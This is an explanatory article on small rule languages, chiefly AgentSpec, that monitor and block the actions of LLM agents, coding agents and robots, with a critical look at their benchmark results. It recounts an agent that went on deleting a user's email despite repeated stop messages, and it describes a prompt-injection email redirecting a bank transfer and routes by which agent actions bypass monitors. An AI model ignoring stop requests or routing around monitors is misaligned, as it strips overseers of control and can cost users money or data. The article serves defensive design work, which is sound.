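# Small rule languages for constraining AI agents at runtime, in software and in robots

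## Runtime rules for language-model agents

A runtime rule for a language-model agent is a short formal statement that limits what the agent may do. A separate program checks every action the agent proposes against the rule before the action takes effect. The agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. People use such agents to answer email, write and run code, pay bills and steer robots, so a bad choice by the model can cost money or break things. Researchers have responded with several small languages for writing such rules. Each is a domain-specific language (DSL), a formal language designed for one job.

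Operating systems and firewalls used this arrangement before language models existed. They place a checking program, which security engineers call a reference monitor, between a program and the things it could damage.

### The agent loop

A run begins with an instruction from the user. A control program, called the harness, passes the instruction to the model with a description of the available tools, which are functions that fetch information or change something in the world. The model then writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run one function with its arguments, such as `transfer(to="Bob", amount=100)`. The harness runs the function and adds the return value to the model's context (the text the model receives at each step). The model then writes another call or marks the task as finished. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe general-purpose assistants this way in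 *Sapien*, and the loop is much the same for coding agents and robots.

The model only produces text. That text can't affect anything, such as a bank account, until the harness (the software that runs the model) acts on it, so a check can run before the harness acts.

The sequence of actions and results so far in one run is the trajectory (some papers call it a trace). Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, treat it as a chain in which states and actions alternate,

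$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_n)$$

where each $a_i$ is an action and each $s_i$ is the agent's state, updated from the latest result. A policy is a set of rules that together determine which actions the agent may take. In effect it is a function: given the trajectory $\tau$ and a proposed action $a$, it returns a decision. The runtime monitor is the program that computes the decision, using predicates, which are tests that return true or false. If a rule fires, the monitor carries out an enforcement action: it may block the call, ask a person, substitute a different action or return feedback to the model.

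### Transfer 100 dollars to Bob

Wang and colleagues introduce their language, AgentSpec, with a user who asks an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob. Bob is the user's son and regularly receives money, so the user wants no interruption. But the user may come to know other Bobs, such as a new employee, and money sent to the wrong one may not come back. Their rule therefore requires a person to confirm any transfer outside the family:

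```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

After the rule's name come the event that sets it off, the condition to test (the exclamation mark means "not") and the response.

Suppose the agent looks Bob up in the address book, finds the son's account and proposes a transfer of 100 dollars to it. The monitor intercepts the call. `is_to_family_member` returns true, so the negated condition is false and the rule does not fire. The bank tool runs and returns a receipt, and the agent reports that the transfer went through.

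Now suppose the address book lists a new colleague called Bob first, and the agent picks his account. The user typed the same words and the call is still well formed, but the predicate returns false, so the rule fires before any money moves. The monitor pauses the agent and shows the user the recipient, and the user refuses the transfer.

An attacker could also cause the wrong transfer on purpose through prompt injection, which means planting text in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it follow the attacker's instructions. An email might claim that Bob has changed banks and give the attacker's account number, and the model might well write a transfer to it. If the predicate compares account numbers with a stored list of family accounts, the rule still fires, because the email doesn't change the list. If the predicate compares only the name "Bob", the money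 goes to the attacker.

### Prompts, judges and rules

The easiest alternative is to put the rule in the prompt. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment research for Meta's superintelligence effort, told an assistant agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses the history to fit the model's context, and the instruction was lost. The agent began deleting mail and continued despite several messages telling it to stop, until she ran to her computer. She later admitted to a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026). Compaction cannot remove a rule in an outside monitor, because that rule is kept outside the model's context.

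In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied a simulated airline service desk. The airline's policy existed only as a document that the model was instructed to follow, and the booking tools accepted any well-formed request. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool raised an error. The researchers then added four fixed checks that read each proposed change and the current database before the change went through. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 trials, and a repeat with 750 fresh trials gave almost the same gain.

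GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, but the problem persisted with the more capable GPT-5.2. The checks still fired in 43 of 250 trials, and success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. However, Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, the confidence interval for the gain extends down to 0.4 points, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2.

Runtime rules also don't require changes to the model's weights. Wang and colleagues attach their monitor to LangChain, a common framework for building agents, without changing the agent's core logic. The monitor runs at three points in the loop: before an action, after a result and at the end of the task. A developer who rents a model over the internet and cannot retrain it can therefore still impose a rule, and can change the rule by editing a file.

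A second language model can act as a judge instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that reads the user's messages to the company's coding agent and the agent's tool calls, then decides whether to block each risky call. A judge can handle questions that nobody wrote a rule for, such as whether "clean up old branches" includes deleting branches on a shared server. But it requires another model call, and its answers can vary, whereas a fixed predicate returns the same answer for the same input and an auditor can read it. A system can also combine the two. For example, Tiffany and colleagues let a rule call a model with a narrow yes-or-no question when no code could answer it.

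### Where the monitor sits

The earliest time to enforce a rule is while the model is still writing. A model produces text in small pieces, and a program can rule out each piece that would lead to a forbidden call, so the model never completes such a call. This requires control over how the model generates text, which a developer using someone else's model may not have.

More often the monitor runs between the finished call and the tool, either inside the harness or in a gateway, a relay between the harness and its tools. There it can read the tool's name and arguments, so a rule about Bob is easy to state.

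*AgentBouncer* (2026) works at a lower level, as a monitor in the operating system. It intercepts system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system to open a file or a network connection. It can block a harmful step hidden inside a tool and let the harmless steps proceed. However, a request to open a connection does not include the connection's purpose, such as paying Bob.

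An embodied agent is one whose actions move a real or simulated robot or vehicle. For such an agent, the monitor can sit between the plan and the controller that drives the motors. In one of Wang and colleagues' household examples, the plan is to fill a mug with water, carry it to a laptop and pour. The monitor allows the early steps but stops the robot before it pours.

All these systems assume that every relevant action passes through the monitor. Tiffany and colleagues state that nothing can bypass theirs. The requirement comes from classical computer security. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) repeats Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor, which must run on every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. The Bob rule fails the first criterion if the agent also has a command line, because a command that contacts the bank's servers directly is not a `Transfer`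 event and does not trigger the rule.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) examines how far the assumption holds. It lists 15 routes by which a model's output can turn into an effect. By its analysis, a simple gateway checks one of these routes, a harness's own permission system checks five, and a monitor in the operating system's core could check 13. Five routes bypass every monitor above the operating system, including background processes that outlive the call that started them. Most of these findings come from analysis, since the test runs covered only four routes. In those runs, a setup with both harness permissions and a gateway checked all seven tool calls, but eight other actions, such as direct network connections and file writes, took effect unchecked. An operating-system monitor missed eight of the 15 test actions, including all seven tool calls, because it lacked the hooks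 needed to catch them.

### What a policy can depend on

The Bob rule is stateless because it checks each transfer on its own. A stateful policy also uses earlier actions and their results. A limit of 300 dollars a day is stateful, since the monitor has to keep a running total. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives a simpler example, in which a program may not send a message after it has read a file. Sending is allowed before then, so the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file.

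Agents often have to act on details they learn only while running. Tiffany and colleagues consider a request to refund "the person who sent me money last week". Nobody can write the recipient or the amount into a rule beforehand, because the agent has to read them from the list of transactions. A list of allowed tools would have to include the transfer tool, and would then permit transfers of any amount to anyone. A stateful policy can require that the recipient and the amount match an entry the agent has read.

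Another distinction concerns what the policy demands of the whole run. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. "No unconfirmed transfer leaves the family" is one: if a run violates it, there is a definite transfer at which the violation occurred, and nothing afterwards can undo it. Formally, let $P$ be the set of acceptable runs. Then $P$ is a safety property if every run $\sigma$ outside it has a finite beginning $\sigma[..i]$ that no continuation $\rho$ can rescue:

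$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \rho:\; \sigma[..i]\,\rho \notin P$$

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that Bob gets his money. An unfinished run can't prove a violation, because the transfer might be the next step. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. If Bob must have his money by Friday, a violation is certain once Friday passes without a payment.

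Schneider proved that a monitor that works by stopping runs can enforce only safety properties. Tiffany and colleagues accept the same limit. If planted text persuades the agent to give up on the task, the agent makes no forbidden call and their monitor has nothing to block. An agent that does nothing also satisfies the Bob rule. Experiments in this field therefore usually report both the share of attacks or accidents that the rules prevent and utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with the rules in force.

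### False blocks and missed violations

A false block stops a legitimate action, while a missed violation lets a harmful one through. For example, a rule may require an agent to ask the user before sending money to any account that is not on a family list. If Bob's allowance goes to a new account that has not yet been added, the agent asks unnecessarily. If someone has added a colleague's account by mistake, the agent sends the money there without asking.

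Fixed rules vary in accuracy. One of the four airline checks was right all 161 times it fired, and another was right only 5% of the time. Anthropic's judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, though there were only 52 of those. The judge's quick first stage alone missed fewer of these actions (6.6%) but blocked more of the ordinary calls (8.5%). *Kairos* (2026) argues that any monitor that can only allow or refuse faces this trade-off, because authorisation often depends on the user's intent and on where data came from, which the monitor can only approximate.

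The Bob rule refers difficult cases to a person, which is a weaker safeguard than it looks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own code or money at stake. People may well do better when their own bank account is at risk. The decline within a session seems more telling. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline should be smaller with a rule that asks only about unusual transfers than with one that asks about everything. With either rule, the monitor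 cannot correct a careless answer. In *Agenra* (2026), another rule language for agents, the monitor checks that an approval exists but does not guarantee that the reviewer judged correctly.

### Why a small language

Developers can write such checks in ordinary code, as Reddy and colleagues did in Python. With a small language, though, someone who does not program can read the Bob rule, and an auditor can go through a whole policy. If the language is restricted enough, software can also analyse the rules before any run, for example to find two that conflict. Languages designed for that kind of analysis are less expressive, often allowing little more than equality tests on data. Tiffany and colleagues therefore let their predicates be arbitrary Python functions and check them only during the run. AgentSpec makes a similar compromise, so anyone auditing the Bob rule also has to read the code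 behind `is_to_family_member`.

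## AgentSpec's rule language and how it intervenes

The Bob rule is written in AgentSpec, which Wang and colleagues at Singapore Management University released in March 2025. In the version of their paper for ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference, they present it as one language for code-running agents, household robots and self-driving cars. They wanted organisations to be able to set their own limits. A hospital may want a person to approve every change an agent makes to a patient's medication, while a research lab may let the same agent change doses freely to speed up its trials. With AgentSpec, each can write its own rules for the agent.

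### The grammar

The grammar is short enough to print whole. A plus sign means one or more, a star means zero or more and a vertical bar separates alternatives:

```
program    =  rule+
rule       =  "rule" name
              "trigger" event
              "check" condition*
              "enforce" response+
              "end"
event      =  state_change | before_action | agent_finish | (domain event)
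condition  =  True | False | !condition | (domain predicate)
response   =  stop | user_inspection | invoke_action(parameters)
              | llm_self_examine
```

A rule has one trigger, any number of conditions and at least one response. All of the conditions must hold.

Three of the triggers work for any agent. `state_change` occurs when the agent's state differs from the previous one, `before_action` when the agent has chosen an action but not yet carried it out, and `agent_finish` when the agent declares the task over. The other triggers are specific to a domain. For household robots, Wang and colleagues use the robot's own actions, such as `find`, `pick`, `slice` and `pour`. Agents that write code have a single trigger of their own, `PythonREPL`, which covers every attempt to run a Python program. The triggers for cars are mostly events around the car, such as `red_light_detected` or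 `rain_started`.

Predicates are also domain-specific. `is_destructive_cmd` tests whether a command could do damage, and `is_fragile_object` tests whether the object a robot is about to throw would break. A predicate can take a constant, as in `front_vehicle_closer_than(10)`, which is true when the vehicle ahead is within 10 metres.

The published examples don't always follow the grammar. The rule that uses this last predicate responds by setting five driving parameters, with lines such as `follow_dist(10)` and `overtake_dist(20)`, but the grammar doesn't include these responses. They are presumably shorthand for `invoke_action`, which Wang and colleagues say can carry out custom responses of this kind in a car.

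### When a rule fires

Formally, a rule $r$ is a triple $(\eta_r, P_r, E_r)$ of an event, a set of predicates and a sequence of enforcement functions. Let $u$ be the user's instruction and $\tau_i$ the trajectory up to step $i$. Each predicate takes both and returns true or false. The rule fires if

$$\eta_r \text{ occurs at step } i \quad\text{and}\quad p(u, \tau_i) = \text{true for every } p \in P_r$$

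Taken literally, this omits the action the agent is about to take, because $\tau_i$ ends with the current state. Wang and colleagues explain in the accompanying text that a predicate for an action trigger also needs the planned action.

When a rule fires, Wang and colleagues say that the agent has violated it, which is a little confusing because the rule's conditions describe what to catch rather than what to permit. This design also means that AgentSpec permits actions by default. If no rule fires, the action goes ahead, even if it is dangerous in a way that nobody anticipated. A rule writer can tighten this for one action at a time by making a rule fire when something is not on an approved list, as the Bob rule does for transfers.

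The trigger determines whether the monitor can prevent an event or only react to it. A `state_change` trigger fires after the change has happened, so it can't stop a mistaken bank transfer. A self-driving car still needs it, because another driver may pull in front while the car itself takes no new action.

### Four ways to intervene

An enforcement function takes a trajectory and returns an altered one. The simplest is `stop`. Let $a_f$ be the action that ends the task, and let $\tau_{i+1}$ be the trajectory as it would look if the planned action went ahead. Then

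$$\text{stop}(\tau_{i+1}) = \tau_{i+1}[:-1] \xrightarrow{a_f} s_i$$

where $[:-1]$ cuts off the last step. The planned action never happens, the state remains $s_i$ and the task is over. The agent doesn't get a second try, even if there was a safe way to do what the user wanted.

With `user_inspection`, the monitor shows the user the current state and waits. If the user agrees, the planned action runs unchanged. If the user refuses, the monitor replaces the planned action with $a_f$, which has the same effect as `stop`. In the Bob example, the user can't reply "yes, but send it to my son" and has to refuse, then give the instruction again.

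`invoke_action` carries out an action $a_p$ that the rule's author chose in advance:

$$\text{invoke}(\tau_i) = \tau_i \xrightarrow{a_p} s_i'$$

It is unclear from the formula whether the agent's own action still runs afterwards. Wang and colleagues describe the aim of enforcement as replacing the planned action with another, so it seems more likely that the planned action doesn't run.

This response goes beyond the monitors in Schneider's proof, which can only halt a run. Taleb (2023) distinguishes runtime verification, which merely signals that a program has misbehaved, from runtime enforcement, which supplies an acceptable run instead. `invoke_action` can even make a robot do something it has forgotten. Suppose a robot must never leave the stove on after cooking. An author could write this (the example is not one of Wang and colleagues' own):

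```
rule @stove_off
trigger agent_finish
check stove_is_on
enforce invoke_action(action="turn off", object="stove")
end
```

When the robot declares the task over, the monitor makes it turn off the stove before finishing. A monitor that can only stop the robot couldn't do this. But the rule is triggered by `agent_finish`, so if the robot never declares the task over, the stove stays on.

The fourth response, `llm_self_examine`, returns the problem to the model. The monitor produces an observation $\omega_r$ which reports that the agent has violated rule $r$. The agent treats it like any other tool result:

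$$s_i' = \Pi(\omega_r), \qquad a_c = \Delta(u, s_i')$$

Here $\Pi$ is the function that turns an observation into a state, and $\Delta$ is the model's choice of an action given the user's instruction and the state. The result, $a_c$, is a corrective action that replaces the one that broke the rule. Unlike with `stop`, the user may still get what they asked for.

It is probably also the weakest of the four responses. The model that proposed the bad action chooses the replacement, and if a planted email misled it the first time, that email may well still be in its context. It would therefore be safer to check the replacement against all the rules before running it. Wang and colleagues say that the system re-evaluates after each action, but their formal definition includes no check between correcting the trajectory and executing it.

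### From LangChain to a car

LangChain runs an agent by calling one function, `iter_next_step`, repeatedly until the task ends. Wang and colleagues intercept this function to add checks at three points. In LangChain, an `AgentAction` represents a call that the model has chosen but the harness has not yet run, an `AgentStep` represents a call with its result, and an `AgentFinish` represents the end of the task. The monitor runs whenever one of these objects appears. They correspond to `before_action`, `state_change` and `agent_finish`, respectively.

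A parser first turns the text of the rules into data that the monitor can use. Wang and colleagues created theirs with ANTLR4, a tool that generates parsers from grammars. At each of the three points, the monitor selects the rules with a matching trigger, calls their predicates and applies the responses of the rules that fire.

AgentSpec can intervene at only three points. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard for the same job, defines eight, including when the agent starts and when user input arrives, before the model reads it. AgentSpec can't intervene at either of these because its earliest check comes after the model has chosen an action.

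To use AgentSpec with a LangChain agent in a new domain, a developer has to supply the predicates and any custom enforcement actions. Moving to another framework also requires finding the places to intercept the agent. For AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, Wang and colleagues suggest intercepting actions at `handle_function_call`, a function in the class `ToolAgent`. They don't say where to intercept results or the end of a task, which a port would need to do if its rules used the other two general triggers.

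AgentSpec's version for Apollo, Baidu's software for self-driving cars, is further from the original design. Apollo has no tool calls to catch, so AgentSpec translates the rules into instructions for Apollo's motion-planning module, which works out the car's path and speed. Not much carries over from LangChain except the form of the rule. The port needs events from the car's sensors, predicates about the car's situation and actions that adjust the planner. Wang and colleagues took predicates and actions from μDrive, an earlier language for controlling self-driving cars that Poskitt and Sun had also worked on. `llm_self_examine` has no obvious meaning here, because Apollo is conventional driving software with no language model to consult.

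### A mug of water and a laptop

The rule against pouring liquid on the wrong things reads:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

"Wettable" here means that an object may safely get wet. The predicate contains a list of such objects, for example houseplants.

The task of pouring a mug of water onto a laptop comes from SafeAgentBench, a collection of household tasks, some dangerous and some harmless, for testing robots. The robot's plan has five steps: find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop and pour.

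At `find mug` the monitor looks for rules triggered by `find`. Since this is the only rule in force, there are none, and the robot finds the mug. The same thing happens when the robot fills the mug, picks it up and finds the laptop. The monitor doesn't call the predicate at any of these steps, even though the user's instruction mentioned the laptop from the start. The trajectory is now

$$s_0 \xrightarrow{\text{find mug}} s_1 \xrightarrow{\text{fill mug}} s_2 \xrightarrow{\text{pick mug}} s_3 \xrightarrow{\text{find laptop}} s_4$$

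and the next planned action is `pour`. This matches the trigger, so the monitor calls `is_into_wettable_object`. But `pour` has no argument. A bank transfer includes its recipient, whereas this action gives no clue where the water would go, so the function has to work that out from the trajectory or the state. The last thing the robot found was the laptop, which is not on the list, so the function returns false. The exclamation mark turns this into true, the rule fires and the monitor ends the task before any water leaves the mug.

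SafeAgentBench also has a harmless version of the task, with a houseplant in place of the laptop. In that version, the function returns true, so the negated condition is false and the robot waters the plant.

Stopping at this point protects the laptop but leaves the robot beside it holding a full mug. *ProbGuard* (2025), later work from Sun's group, is designed to intervene sooner. It models the agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, a set of probabilities for moving from one simplified state to the next, and uses it to predict violations. It might therefore stop a robot carrying a mug of water before the robot reaches the laptop. But a monitor that acts on predictions can also stop a robot that was only going to put the mug down.

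The pouring rule also applies only to `pour`. The robot can `throw` and `drop` things too, but these are separate events, so it could throw the full mug at the laptop without triggering the rule. A developer who wants to protect the laptop needs a rule for each action that could wet it.

### The Python behind the rule

Wang and colleagues implement predicates as Python functions that take the user's instruction and the trajectory. One simple way to write the function for the pouring rule would be:

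```python
def is_into_wettable_object(user_input, trajectory):
    for step in reversed(trajectory):
        if step.action == "find":
            return step.object in {"houseplant", "sink"}
    return False
```

The function searches backwards through the trajectory for the most recent `find` and looks up the object in the list. If the robot hasn't found anything yet, the last line returns `False`, so the rule fires and the robot stops. If the programmer had written `True` there, the robot would pour, even though the text of the rule would be the same.

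The rule language combines predicates only with "and" and "not". A rule author who needs "or" can write two rules with the same response, so rules can cover any combination of the available predicates that uses "and", "or" and "not". The language has no variables, no quantifiers (such as "for every payment" or "there is a payment") and no temporal operators (such as "before" or "until"). *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) introduces a language called Agent-C, whose grammar has all three. Its operators include `Before`, `After`, `Forall` and `Exists`, and a condition can refer to the output of a call.

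To require that a refund go only to someone who has already sent the user money, an AgentSpec rule author has to define a predicate, say `matches_incoming_payment`, and write the matching in Python. The predicate can check anything that a program can compute from the trajectory, so AgentSpec handles stateful policies as well as stateless ones. Because this logic is in the Python code, stateful and stateless rules look the same, and automated analysis of the rule text alone before a run reveals little about what a rule enforces.

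AgentSpec's rules have no variables, so a rule cannot link the data in one condition to the data in another. For example, one of Wang and colleagues' rules for code agents requires user inspection if a program meets two conditions. The first, `request_untrusted_source`, is true if the program contacts a website that is not on an approved list. The second, `write_to_io`, is true if the program outputs something. The rule is meant to catch programs that fetch text from an unapproved site and print it. But each predicate tests the program separately, so a program that fetches the page, discards it and prints "done" would also meet both conditions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracking data through the program would be more accurate, but consider the simpler check sufficient as a first safeguard. They would have to do this tracking inside a predicate, since the rule has no way to refer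 to the fetched text.

A predicate can also check for less than its name implies. To detect file deletion, Wang and colleagues suggest a function that searches the agent's program for commands such as `os.system("rm")`. A search for that command alone would miss other ways to delete a file in Python, such as `os.remove`. Someone who reads only `is_destructive_cmd` in a rule would reasonably assume that it covers both.

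A language model can also write these functions in Python. The developer gives it a description of the agent's domain and tools, the requirement in ordinary words (such as "do not throw valuable things into garbage can") and a few sample functions. In tests, some of the generated functions were too narrow and others banned harmless actions, so they need at least as much review as human-written code.

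Predicates are ordinary code, so they can also crash. Wang and colleagues assume that every predicate returns true or false, and they don't specify what happens when one fails with an error. If the monitor skips the rule, the dangerous action goes ahead. Microsoft's specification explicitly requires "fail-closed" handling of such errors, a security engineering term for refusing the action when a check crashes.

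### When several rules fire at once

At each step, the monitor takes every rule that fires and applies each of that rule's enforcement functions to the trajectory. Wang and colleagues don't give an order for the rules, and the order can matter a great deal.

Suppose a household adds a second rule to the one about pouring, using `invoke_action` to make the robot put the mug down when it is about to pour near electronics. At the laptop, both rules fire. If `stop` comes first, the trajectory ends with the finishing action $a_f$, and then the monitor adds putting the mug down. The last action is no longer $a_f$, so by the definition the robot continues its task and may try to pour again. If `invoke_action` comes first, `stop` removes the last step, which is now putting the mug down, and the robot finishes with the mug still in its hand. The household presumably wanted the robot to put the mug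 down and then stop, but neither order does this. The software may behave more sensibly than the formulas, for instance by carrying out an invoked action immediately, but the definition doesn't guarantee that.

It is also unclear whether the monitor tests the conditions once for all rules or again after each response. If it tests them only once, a `stop` rule triggered by a dangerous action would end the task even if another rule's `llm_self_examine` had already led the model to replace that action with a harmless one. Testing again after each response would avoid this. A smaller problem arises when "or" is written as two rules that both use `user_inspection`. If both conditions hold, the user has to answer the same question twice.

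Other rule systems have had the same problem. Red Hat's *Execution control in the decision engine* describes an engine that puts all matching rules on an agenda and orders them with a conflict resolution strategy. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* specification covers evaluation order, priorities and conflicts between policies. AgentSpec could adopt a simple version, in which the monitor tests all rules against the same trajectory and `stop` overrides every other response.

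That would settle the conflict over the mug in favour of stopping, but it wouldn't help when two driving rules change the same setting. One rule might set the following distance to 10 metres because a vehicle is close, and another to 20 because it is raining. If the monitor applies them in the wrong order, the car follows at 10 metres in the rain. Preventing this would require specifying that the longer distance is safer, and the grammar has no way to do that.

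## AgentSpec tested on code, household robots and driving

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs Python programs, on a simulated household robot and on the driving software Apollo. They report that their rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs, every household hazard and every driving violation. Their ICSE 2026 abstract gives the same headline figures as their 2025 preprint, which also breaks down the code and household results by category.

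### Risky programs

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on code using RedCode-Exec, part of a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RedCode*. RedCode-Exec tests whether an agent will execute risky code, with 30 cases in each of 25 risk categories. One case asks the agent to add a destructive alias for `sudo`, a common administrator's command, to a file that the command line reads when it starts. The next person to type `sudo` would then trigger the damage.

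Wang and colleagues wrote one rule for each category and acted as the user. When a rule fired, they read the program and let it run if it could not cause harm.

The agent tried to run a program 422 times. In the other cases it refused, including all 30 that asked it to delete sensitive files. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs, or 79%. No rule fired in two categories, "miss default case bug" and "duplicate key in associative list". Wang and colleagues looked at the 58 programs in these categories and found that the agent had not written the bug that the instruction asked for, so there was nothing to catch. They don't show how they arrived at "over 90%", but leaving out these 58 programs gives 91%.

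| Programs counted | Programs | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 categories | 422 | 333 | 79% |
| Without the two categories where the agent never wrote the bug | 364 | 333 | 91% |
| Also without flagged programs that the inspectors found harmless | 306 | 275 | 90% |

The last row is there because Wang and colleagues let some of the flagged programs run. By coincidence there were also 58 of these, so about one alarm in six was false by the inspectors' judgement. For example, they approved all 24 programs in the category "unsafe deserialization". Deserialisation turns stored bytes back into Python objects, and with Python's `pickle` module it can run code that an attacker has hidden in the bytes. The bytes in these programs were harmless.

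Without the harmless programs, the rules caught 275 of 306, or just under 90%. This treats all 31 unflagged programs as harmful, so the true rate may be higher. Twenty-two of the 31 belong to the category for side-channel vulnerabilities, in which a program leaks a secret indirectly, for instance through its running time. The rule for this category flagged only 3 of 25 programs. Wang and colleagues don't explain whether the rule was too narrow or the agent had again written safe code.

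The headline figure still roughly holds, but it comes from an odd mix of programs. The agent refused most of the instructions that sound most dangerous. Seven categories, including reading, copying and deleting sensitive files and opening a reverse shell (a connection that gives an outsider control of the machine), produced just 26 programs from 210 cases. Predictable cryptography produced 30 programs, and buggy regular expressions (patterns for searching text) produced 29. Flaws like these do damage mainly when someone later relies on the code, so the result is much better evidence about spotting bad code than about stopping destructive actions.

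The test also contains no harmless programming tasks. A rule that flagged every Python program would have scored 100%, so the results can't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work. For example, the rule against printing text from unapproved websites would flag a script that prints tomorrow's weather if nobody had approved the weather site. A person also has to read each flagged program. In this test, researchers studied each program closely, whereas ordinary users approve nearly every permission prompt.

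### Household hazards

To test AgentSpec on a household robot, Wang and colleagues used SafeAgentBench, a collection of simulated household tasks, and sorted its hazardous tasks into ten categories. Without rules, the robot carried out 79% of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things, 69% of those that damaged property and 15% of those that risked an electric shock. With AgentSpec, it carried out none of the hazardous tasks, though it had also completed none of the tasks involving liquid and spill damage without rules. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

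This is a better test than the one on code because it includes harmless tasks. A loss of about 4 points seems small compared with the hazards avoided. A crude rule that banned all pouring would have caused a larger loss, since the robot could no longer water the plants.

But the robot wasn't very capable. Without any rules it failed at 41% of the safe tasks, and in six of the ten hazardous categories it failed more often than it succeeded. A more capable robot might find more ways around rules such as the one on pouring. The measure also doesn't penalize a monitor for acting late, because it counts only whether the robot completed the hazardous instruction. Stopping the last step is enough for a score of zero, even if the robot has already carried a full mug to the laptop.

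SafeAgentBench is also limited because it puts the hazard in the instruction itself, whereas a real robot may cause an accident while doing something sensible. This matters less for AgentSpec than for a model that has to recognise a dangerous request, because the pouring rule fires regardless of why the robot is pouring.

### Apollo's borrowed rules

The driving test has eight scenarios in which Apollo had broken a traffic law, crashed or got stuck. In one, it entered a junction on a red light, and in another it drove faster than 30 km/h in fog or rain. Wang and colleagues report a 100% pass rate with the rules in force, but they don't state how many times they ran each scenario.

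Apollo is a poor stand-in for a language-model agent. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) describes it as a mixture of neural networks, none of them LLMs, and hand-written control logic. When an AgentSpec rule changes a setting such as the following distance, Apollo's planner always takes the new value as an input, whereas a language model may misread or ignore a warning. The perfect score is evidence that AgentSpec's format can express driving rules, but it shows very little about whether a rule can restrain a language model.

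The rules came from earlier work by the same group. *μDrive* (2024) reported that suitable rules in its event-based language could bring Apollo to 100% compliance with complex Chinese traffic regulations. *FixDrive* (2025) automated the rule writing with a multimodal model, which can read images as well as text. The model studies the record of a violation or near-miss and writes a μDrive program to make a repeat less likely. The analysis takes 15 minutes and costs $0.08 per violation.

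Wang and colleagues translated FixDrive's rules into AgentSpec and then tested them on law-breaking scenarios from FixDrive. These were the kinds of incident the rules were meant to fix, and quite possibly the same incidents, so a perfect score mostly confirms that the translation worked.

### Had the rule authors seen the test cases?

The code and household tests have a milder version of this problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules could overfit, meaning they could fit the test cases but fail elsewhere. To reduce this risk, they say they developed the rules on a tenth of the risky cases and tested them on the rest.

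This doesn't match the results for the hand-written code rules. The agent tried to run 30 programs in each of three categories, and each category has only 30 cases. Unless the agent ran several programs for one case, those results must include the cases set aside for development. The split probably applies to a separate experiment in which a language model wrote the rules.

Wang and colleagues wrote the code rules by hand from detailed descriptions of each risk. Anyone with those descriptions would know which 25 kinds of risk to expect, even without reading the test cases, whereas a company that deploys a coding agent has no such list.

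AgentSpec cites the coverage of 750 risky programming cases by 25 rules, or 30 cases per rule, as evidence that its rules generalise. But each rule was written for one category of 30 cases, so the ratio comes from the design of the benchmark. The household rules are more persuasive. Twelve of them covered 250 hazardous cases, and the pouring rule alone covered 96. It fires for any pouring target that isn't on its list, so its author didn't need to think of laptops in particular.

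### Rules written by o1

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write the rules. The prompt included three sample rules with their predicates. For code and the robot, they added a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested the rules on the rest. They added no driving scenarios because they had too few.

The rules that o1 wrote caught 87.26% of the risky code. This equals 589 of the 675 remaining cases, which suggests that Wang and colleagues tested the rules on all of them, including those where the agent had refused to write a program. If so, the figure isn't comparable with the 91% for hand-written rules. Some of o1's rules failed because they copied the examples too closely. A rule to protect configuration files covered the files and directories in the examples but missed similar ones.

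The household result is harder to read, because Wang and colleagues use 95.56% for two different quantities. They call it the rules' precision, and they also say that the rules caught 95.56% of the risky cases, which is recall. Let $TP$ be the number of hazardous tasks that the rules flagged, $FP$ the number of harmless tasks they flagged and $FN$ the number of hazardous tasks they missed. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

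Wang and colleagues report a recall of 70.96%. If that were right, the rules would have missed 29% of the hazards, so they could not have caught 95.56%.

Wang and colleagues may have swapped the labels for precision and recall. After setting aside the examples, they had 225 hazardous tasks left, and flagging 215 of them would be a recall of 95.56%. If the rules also flagged 88 harmless tasks, 215 of 303 flags were correct, a precision of 70.96%. The paper also says recall could be calculated because SafeAgentBench includes safe tasks, but precision, not recall, depends on safe tasks. This reconstruction from percentages could be wrong. If the labels were swapped, o1's rules missed few hazards but nearly three in ten of their alarms were false, whereas the published labels mean that the rules missed many hazards but their alarms were almost always right.

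Wang and colleagues found both missed hazards and false alarms. One rule was meant to stop the robot from misplacing a lighted candle, but it didn't check whether the robot was picking one up. Another didn't treat heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. The false alarms came largely from vague requirements. When the requirement was to avoid pouring liquids with unsafe results, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but vague requirements could still cause errors with any model.

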